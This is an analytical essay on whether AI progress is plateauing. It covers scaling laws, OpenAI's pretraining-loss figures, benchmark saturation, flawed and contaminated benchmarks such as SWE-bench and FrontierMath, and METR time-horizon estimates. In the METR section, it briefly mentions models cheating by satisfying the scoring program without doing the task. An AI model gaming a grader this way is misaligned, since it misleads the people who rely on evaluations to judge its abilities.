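To show that the law has broken, a developer would need several larger models to come in well above their forecast losses, with misses it could not trace to bugs or bad data. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes one such forecast. The company fitted a curve of the form above to the losses of a series of small models and extrapolated it to GPT-4, which used at least 10,000 times as much compute as any of them. The prediction was accurate. Outsiders almost never see forecasts like this. The 2024 reports about Orion don't show that the law has broken, because they didn't make clear whether OpenAI's targets were forecasts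 of loss.

If the problem is cost, companies' behavior is the evidence. A developer would train a larger model, get roughly the error it expected, and then go back to smaller models because spending the money elsewhere brought larger gains. Prices and withdrawn products are useful evidence that outsiders can see.

The claim that lower error has stopped being useful is close to Marcus's 2022 argument. To test it properly, a developer would take two base models (models fresh from pretraining) with clearly different losses, give both the same further training, and compare them on new tasks. If the model with the lower loss had no advantage, and this happened with several pairs, more pretraining would no longer improve capability, however much the developer spent on it. Even then, reinforcement learning could still produce gains.

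### GPT-4.5 and the price of size

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the finished version of Orion, in February 2025 and described it as its largest model. Altman warned that it was giant and expensive and would not get top benchmark scores. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, thought everything about it was a little better, but in ways that were hard to pinpoint.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 clearly outperformed GPT-4o, the company's usual model at the time. It answered about 63% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, up from 38% for GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it scored 37%, up from 9%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87% on the same competition. OpenAI charged software developers $75 for every million tokens that GPT-4.5 read, thirty times the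 price for GPT-4o. In April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July and steered customers to the cheaper GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.5 is poor evidence that lower error had become useless, because it answered many more factual questions correctly, and that makes a model more useful. It is much better evidence about cost, because a small model with reasoning training was far better at mathematics at a fraction of the price.

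OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of earlier generations. Epoch AI thought OpenAI could gain more in the time available by spending on post-training for a smaller model than by attempting another giant run. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. GPT-5's modest reception is therefore weak evidence about the scaling law, because OpenAI had not tried a larger training run.

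### When the text runs out

The formula for compute has a hidden condition. It assumes that a developer with more compute trains a larger model on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave size and text separate terms:

*L* = *E* + *a*·*N*<sup>−*p*</sup> + *b*·*D*<sup>−*q*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The lowercase letters are constants that the researchers fit to results. Hoffmann and colleagues found that *N* and *D* should grow in roughly equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text.

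If there is no more text, *D* stops growing and the last term stays the same however large the model becomes. The loss then levels off above *E*. On a chart of loss against compute, the law would appear to have failed, although the fuller formula predicts this result. Running out of text would also be a more serious obstacle than cost, because spending more on size alone would bring smaller and smaller improvements.

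*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes shrinks and eventually disappears.

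Developers can also get more training text from synthetic data, which AI models write. In a 2024 Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the previous generation's output. The models first lost the rarer features of human text and eventually produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse did not occur when they kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what a sensible developer would do. Synthetic data is probably most useful in programming and mathematics, where software can filter out wrong answers. A data shortage should therefore appear later in those subjects than in, say, history or literary prose.

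### OpenAI's figures

Google and Anthropic have both maintained since late 2025 that pretraining still improves models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, gave part of the credit to better pretraining. He called the jump from Gemini 2.5 as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains. Neither man published a series of pretraining losses, and both work for companies that sell AI models.

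*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

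*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the whole decline on the first line, and loss was close to flat for the rest of that period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

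GPT-4.5 was the exception. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so one large run in early 2025 had already lowered the loss to a level that OpenAI's main models reached only about a year later. This fits the cost explanation very well, because size lowered the error when OpenAI paid for it, and OpenAI then stopped paying for a while.

Raschka (2026) takes the series as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the measurements are sound, he is right about 2026. But the figures up to the end of 2025 form an almost flat line with one expensive exception, and someone who saw them then might reasonably have suspected a limit. Those years now look like a lull on this measure.

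It is still unclear from the figures whether the scaling law held, because the chart has dates on its horizontal axis and OpenAI did not give the compute behind each model. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the compute from the loss either, because they don't know *α* or *E* for this sample of code, and the result depends heavily on both. Going from 0.91 to 0.80 with an *α* of 0.05 would take about 13 times the compute if *E* were zero, but more than 500 times if *E* were 0.5. With an *E* of 0.5 and an *α* of 0.15, it would take only 8 times.

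Better methods could also have lowered the whole curve, so that the same compute gives a lower loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the method isn't exhausted, but rather weak evidence about any particular formula.

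### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took its measurements. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a total error of 91, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 95 longer tokens and the model predicts it exactly as well, the error per token rises to 0.96. An uncorrected change in this direction would have made the flat years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were. It would not explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

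The choice of code is a more serious limitation. Companies have worked hard to make models better at programming, so newer models may have seen a larger share of code in pretraining. Their loss on code would then fall faster than their loss on other text. Synthetic data should also work best for code, so a severe shortage of human prose might not show up in OpenAI's series at all. Repeating the measurement on ordinary prose written after the models finished training would be a good check.

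Independent measurements are scarce. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If that is accurate, a second company has reached a loss well below GPT-4's, so the low loss is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's models. But this is a single figure from the company that built the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that such scores may be hard to compare between companies because their training data and tokenizers differ.

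### Does lower error still bring new skills?

Pachocki believes that it does, and he links particular abilities to particular levels of loss.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive use of written-out reasoning |
| about 0.76 | a later model, which OpenAI does not name | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
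| 0.68 to 0.70 | models still to come | unknown |

The mathematics results are the best evidence in the table. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Free Press Journal reports that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to the model at about 0.76. The problems were of the same kind before and after, so the comparison is something like a test of the new base model. But the newer model may also have had better reinforcement learning or more time to think, in which case pretraining would not account for all of the improvement.

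In the years before 2026, pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models went from ordinary chat to long programming jobs. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss is therefore a poor guide to the finished product's capability, which can improve rapidly while loss stays flat.

Pachocki would answer that post-training only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. In his view, reasoning models were possible because GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing. The argument is plausible. If it is right, years of gains on a nearly constant base were using up what pretraining had supplied, and a long halt in pretraining would eventually stop gains from other methods too. The fall in loss since February 2026 makes that less of a worry for now.

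The table is also weak as a forecast. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and he does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, so almost any new ability at that level would seem to confirm his view. To put the claim to a test it could fail, a sceptic could fairly ask OpenAI to name a few tasks beforehand, run two base models with different losses through the same post-training, and publish both results.

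### The AI100 panel on the limits of scaling

Stanford's AI100 report of November 2026 is the most authoritative recent statement that scaling is reaching limits. It was written by a panel of 12 experts led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists first among the report's main conclusions that scaling, which drove the main advances of the past five years, is "running into data and compute constraints".

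This supports the claim about cost more than the other two claims about a wall. The panel complains about the price of compute and, as Constantin reports, also judges that "AI is not yet paying its way". If that is right, investors may hesitate to fund the next tenfold increase even when the scaling law predicts the loss fairly exactly. The history of GPT-4.5 is consistent with the panel's view.

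The panel's point about data is different, because a shortage of text can flatten the loss even when money is plentiful. But that wouldn't mean the law had failed, since the fuller formula predicts what happens when text runs out. To show that the law had failed, the panel would need cases in which developers had enough text and compute and still missed their forecasts. The conclusions Smith lists include no such cases.

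The panel also concludes that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach. It does not claim that better models have stopped gaining useful skills.

The panel published on 10 November, twelve days before OpenAI's loss figures came out, so it could not have taken them into account. The figures count against the stronger reading that pretraining can bring little further improvement. They do not refute the panel, because OpenAI gives heavy investment as one of the main reasons for the improvement, and the improvement is in code, where data limits should matter least. The panel had also allowed for such surprises. It warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and it expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace continues.

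## When benchmark scores flatten, what has reached its limit?

When scores on a benchmark stop rising, the cause is usually the benchmark itself. Either its questions have become too easy for the best models, or the questions that models still fail contain mistakes. This happened to several of the best-known tests of 2025 and 2026. Rising scores can also be misleading, because models may have seen the answers in training. A flat score is good evidence of a plateau only if the test is sound, new to the models and hard enough to leave them room to improve.

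### Why gains shrink near the top

The item-response formula behind Epoch AI's indices also works for a whole test:

*p* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the test score and *b* is the test's overall difficulty. Suppose the slope *a* is 1 and the best model's ability *θ* rises by one unit each period.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Score if 16% of tasks are impossible |
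|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | | 10% |
| −1 | 27% | 15 | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 82% |

Ability grows steadily throughout, but the gain in score falls from 23 points to 3. Someone who saw only the last three scores might conclude that progress was ending. A test that is far too hard also understates progress, since a rise in ability from −4 to −3 adds only about 3 points.

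The last column shows what happens when mistakes make 16% of the tasks impossible to pass. The score then levels off at 84%, and an observer who thought the test was sound would suppose that the models still had a lot to learn. In one of its indices, Epoch AI allows for such limits, and for lucky guesses, before fitting the formula:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

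If a four-option exam has a guessing rate of 25% and enough faulty questions to cap the score at 90%, a raw score of 80% is 0.55/0.65, or 85%, of the way from guessing to the cap. This correction requires knowing the cap, which is often the hardest part.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classed 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks as highly saturated. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when the top models are practically tied. The figure of 29 is rough because it depends on how the standard error was estimated. The paper treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. Using the full *n* instead barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks,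 but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models are tied but score well below the maximum. Stagnation on a sound test is much better evidence of a plateau than saturation, because the models had room to improve. But it isn't enough to show one, because five companies' models can be tied today and all be far better than last year's best.

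### SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which o3 set a record in 2024, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model passes a task if its code satisfies hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original human fix. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In the last column of the table, a similar rise, from 74% to 80%, takes a full unit of ability, as much as the earlier rise from 23% to 42%.

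OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required details that the task description left out. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed unless the model used that name.

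Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the best models had nearly reached it. The cap could have been lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at only 5 to 10%.

But scores later rose above 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026. That is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps the reviewers were too strict, or newer models are better at guessing what hidden tests require. The models may also have known the answers.

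OpenAI had found good evidence of this kind of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the task never explicitly asked for and named the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced parts of the original descriptions or fixes. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

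The slow rise in SWE-bench Verified scores before February 2026 therefore probably understated progress, and the later rise to 97% probably overstates it.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After OpenAI audited that test too, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. Models had scored well above the remaining 70%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some hidden tests accept incomplete fixes, which the human reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Such flaws raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so nobody can tell the net effect without checking the tasks.

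### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, the best score on a corrected set of problems was 97.6%.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | original | 2% |
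| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | original | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | corrected | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | corrected | 97.6% |

The scores on the original version come from Epoch AI. The scores on the corrected version come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, as republished by the software company Vellum.

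In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, for the set released that June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If none of those 19 had been solvable as first written and marked, no model could have scored above 62% on the original test. Scores that levelled off near 60% would then have looked like a limit on AI's mathematical ability, even though errors in the problems had caused the plateau.

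Some of the errors were in the grading. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI's staff found a fault in the program that graded one problem. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it but received no credit.

The two versions' scores don't form one continuous series because the corrections themselves raised scores, so Epoch AI ran some older models on the new version. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's findings, the ranking of models stayed much the same. The correction also doesn't easily explain the large differences between models on the corrected set. The percentages match 30, 36 and 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

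Only one problem is left to solve, so the test can measure almost no further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* therefore claims that the model "saturates" the test.

Harder tests already exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 of the problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. Models therefore have plenty of room to improve, and there were no known solutions to leak when the problems were chosen. But the test may be too hard to measure progress, because the next model could be considerably better and still solve only two problems.

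A score can also mislead because it depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages its memory and actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve in full, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI advertised the higher score. The lower one came from the benchmark's standard interface, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, so it is the one to compare with the March score.

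Even the lower figure is an enormous gain in six months. But the same model's scores differed by 37 points between the harnesses, which is more than most companies gain from one model to the next. A change of harness could easily create a false leap or hide a stall. Epoch AI has made smaller changes of this kind to its own tests. In November 2025, it increased tenfold the amount of text a model may use on FrontierMath, after models kept reaching the limit. In February 2026, it rebuilt its SWE-bench harness, which improved scores significantly.

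### How the ECI joins old tests to new ones

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* how the Epoch Capabilities Index calculates the relative difficulty of benchmarks. They apply the item-response formula to a model's average score on each benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

Suppose a model scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one, with *a* equal to 1 for both. Its ability is two units above the difficulty of the old test and two below that of the new one, so the new test is four units harder. If a later model scores 50% on the new test, it is two units more capable than the first, even if nobody ran it on the old test.

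Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Since the formula depends only on differences, the scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, so the researchers set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande.

The published index doesn't suggest a slowdown by mid-2026. On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which correspond to 130 and 150 on the index, so one unit is worth about 24 points and the later rate is about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the index rose at about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

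The doubling in 2024 is less certain than the continued rise. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. Their simulations concerned accelerations, so we can't use them to estimate how often the index would falsely indicate a plateau.

The harder tests that keep the index rising add uncertainty, because a test's difficulty is hard to estimate when every model does badly on it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests.

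People design new benchmarks to distinguish between existing models, and many recent ones emphasise mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, at which reasoning models excel. Adding these benchmarks to the index shifts what it measures towards those models' strengths, which may explain some of the acceleration in 2024. The models' gains on the tests are real, but a single score can't show how much of the acceleration comes from the change in benchmarks.

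### A slowdown can depend on the scale

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. These look like very different kinds of progress, but they may be the same progress on two scales. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts one into the other fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability scores here use the index's original scale. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. It implies that the time horizon doubles with every 4.5 points on the index, so a steady gain of 15 points a year would multiply it by about 10 each year. A model at 150 would have a time horizon of 3 hours, one at 165 about 31 hours, and one at 180 about 310 hours.

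This matters for plateaus because a slowdown on one scale can vanish on the other. Suppose the time horizon grows by 10 hours every year:

| Time horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | | |
| 20 hours | 10 | 4.5 |
| 30 hours | 10 | 2.6 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 1.9 |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured in hours, but on the index it slows by more than half in two years. Two people could therefore look at the same models and disagree about whether AI was slowing down, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

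Neither hours nor the index has units that we can trust the way we trust degrees of temperature. Hours are appealing because employers pay for labour by the hour, though equal differences in hours may not mean equal differences in ability. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. On the index, the step is about 6 points by the conversion formula, which looks more reasonable. But the index's equal steps come from the assumption that scores follow the curve σ, and another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and space the models differently.

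A finding that progress has slowed depends on the scale, but a finding that no new model beats the old ones holds under any rescaling that keeps better models above worse ones. If no new model beats the old best in hours, none beats it in index points, the logarithm of hours, or any other measure that rises with hours.

This gives the strict half of the definition of a plateau a firm basis. The other half, a near-halt, lacks one, because a gain that is tiny on one scale may be large on another. Anyone who predicts a near-halt should say in advance which unit they mean and how small a gain would count as one. It also helps to look at particular tasks, for instance by checking whether a new model can do any that every earlier model failed.

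Rescaling one measure preserves the order of the models, but changing the mix of tests may not. A new model might be better at coding and worse at interpreting images, so whether it holds the record depends on how the tests are weighted. The order is also only as reliable as the scores, so a tie on a saturated test is no evidence that nobody has overtaken the leader.

### How rising scores can hide a plateau

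The main danger so far has been a false alarm, but a real plateau could also go unnoticed because scores keep rising. This could happen if models learned more and more of the answers to public tests. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, so the 97% score on it may be partly due to that exposure.

FrontierMath offers a partial check on whether leaked answers have raised scores. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If leaks had helped a model, it should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones held back. On the easier tiers, it did better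 on the accessible problems, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts eight problems that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved at least once, and five of them were held back, which also points away from leaks. With so few problems, these comparisons could miss a small advantage, but they make it unlikely that leaks explain most of the progress.

A company can also train a model for a test without seeing any of the answers, by using thousands of similar tasks. Keeping the test private does little to prevent this. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though this is weak evidence because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. Such training produces a real skill, but it may be much narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

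Even a correct answer may not be useful work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. They would have rejected many of the changes. Only three of the benchmark's 12 projects had a reviewer, so the rejection rate could differ for the other nine. Still, a model could learn to pass more tests for years without producing more code that maintainers would accept.

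The choice of which tasks to keep can have a similar effect. Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100, and reviewers then discard 20 that it failed. Its score rises to 75% although the model has not changed. It is right to discard faulty problems, but a fair comparison requires scoring older models again on the remaining ones, as Epoch AI did for a selection of models. A subtler risk is that researchers gradually drop whole kinds of work, such as judging a research plan or editing an essay, because they are expensive to grade. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An index built from such tests could keep rising even if AI stopped improving at everything else.

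### A test that could reveal a plateau

A good test for a plateau would use tasks written after the models finished training, and replace them regularly. Experts would check every task and its grading beforehand, and estimate how many faults remained, to establish the highest achievable score. The test should also include work that software cannot grade, marked by people who don't know which model produced it. OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, is roughly this kind of test. Few tests work this way because it is expensive.

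The tasks should range from easy to currently impossible, with the best model scoring somewhere near the middle. There is a mathematical reason for this. On a test of *n* tasks, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is approximately

1 / (*a*√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)))

With 500 tasks, a score of 50% and *a* equal to 1, the error is about 0.09 units of ability. With the 41 private problems of Tier 4, it is 0.31 at a score of 50% and about 1.0 at Astra's 97.6%. So at the top of a small test, chance alone can hide a difference in ability as large as a whole row of the first table.

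In the first round of testing, every model should use the same harness and budget. A second round could let each company use the setup that suits its model best. If scores were flat in the first round but rose in the second, progress would now be coming from the software around the model.

The most valuable addition would be to test older models as well. Suppose GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and the leading models of 2026 score progressively higher on a fresh test, but the next two generations score no higher than the 2026 models. The earlier gains would show that the test can detect progress, so the flat result would be hard to blame on bad questions. If the newest models still kept improving on old public benchmarks, the most likely explanation for those gains would be contamination or narrow practice.

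Even so, a single flat result of this kind could be a lull until developers have had time to train substantially larger systems.

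## What would a plateau look like in task-horizon data?

In task-horizon data, a plateau would be a series of new frontier models, released over about a year, that could not complete longer tasks than their predecessors, even though the test still included tasks too difficult for them. No such series has appeared, but for most of 2026 METR's tasks were too short to reveal one. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that horizons on real research work are far shorter than those METR measures, and that OpenAI's may be growing more slowly.

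### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled programmers and specialists in machine learning and security to do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, so a very slow worker counts for less than in an ordinary average. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the suite that METR used for the first part of 2026 had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

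Next, the model attempts each task in six independent runs, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The original study used around eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and METR's staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task.

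METR then fits a curve to the results for each model:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. The two terms on the right cancel at the 50% horizon, so that horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2<sup>(*α* − 1.39)/*β*</sup>.

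Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a *β* of 0.6. The curve then predicts an 88% chance of success on a half-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task, 35% on a ten-hour task and 23% on a twenty-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a fifth of its 50% horizon. With a smaller *β*, success would fall more gradually with task length, and the two horizons would be further apart.

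The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Repeating a run therefore adds less information than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

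### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

These are selected 50% horizons from METR's series.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | When METR published the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | January 2026 |
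| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes | March 2026 (320 in January) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the recent pace, so it barely changes the trend. But someone who compared a corrected new figure with an uncorrected old one could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

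Changing the tasks affects measured horizons more. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 137 minutes on its original suite and 214 minutes on the enlarged suite it adopted in January. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the enlarged suite, re-estimated 14 of the 33 models with older figures, and most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. METR acknowledged that changing the tasks slightly changes what it is estimating. Horizons from different suites shouldn't be plotted on one trend line unless some models have been tested on both.

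The rate of growth depends heavily on where the line starts. These are METR's January estimates, before the correction:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If horizons went back to doubling every six or seven months, growth would be normal compared with the whole series, but less than half as fast as the trend in models from 2024 onwards. Neither comparison would show a plateau, because horizons would still be growing. At least one analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, even though it also expected very capable AI soon.

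Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* illustrates how much error the choice can introduce into a forecast. In early 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon at about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

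Steps from one model to the next are even less reliable. The horizon's implied doubling time was four and a half months from o3 to GPT-5, about six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, and less than two months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. An observer could have declared a slowdown in December 2025 or an explosion the following February, with little evidence for either.

### What flat horizons would have to show

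METR's confidence intervals are wide. When it first reported on GPT-5, the 95% interval ran from about 1 to 4.5 hours. The interval for its first Opus 4.6 estimate, before the correction, was 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings, which is 16 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

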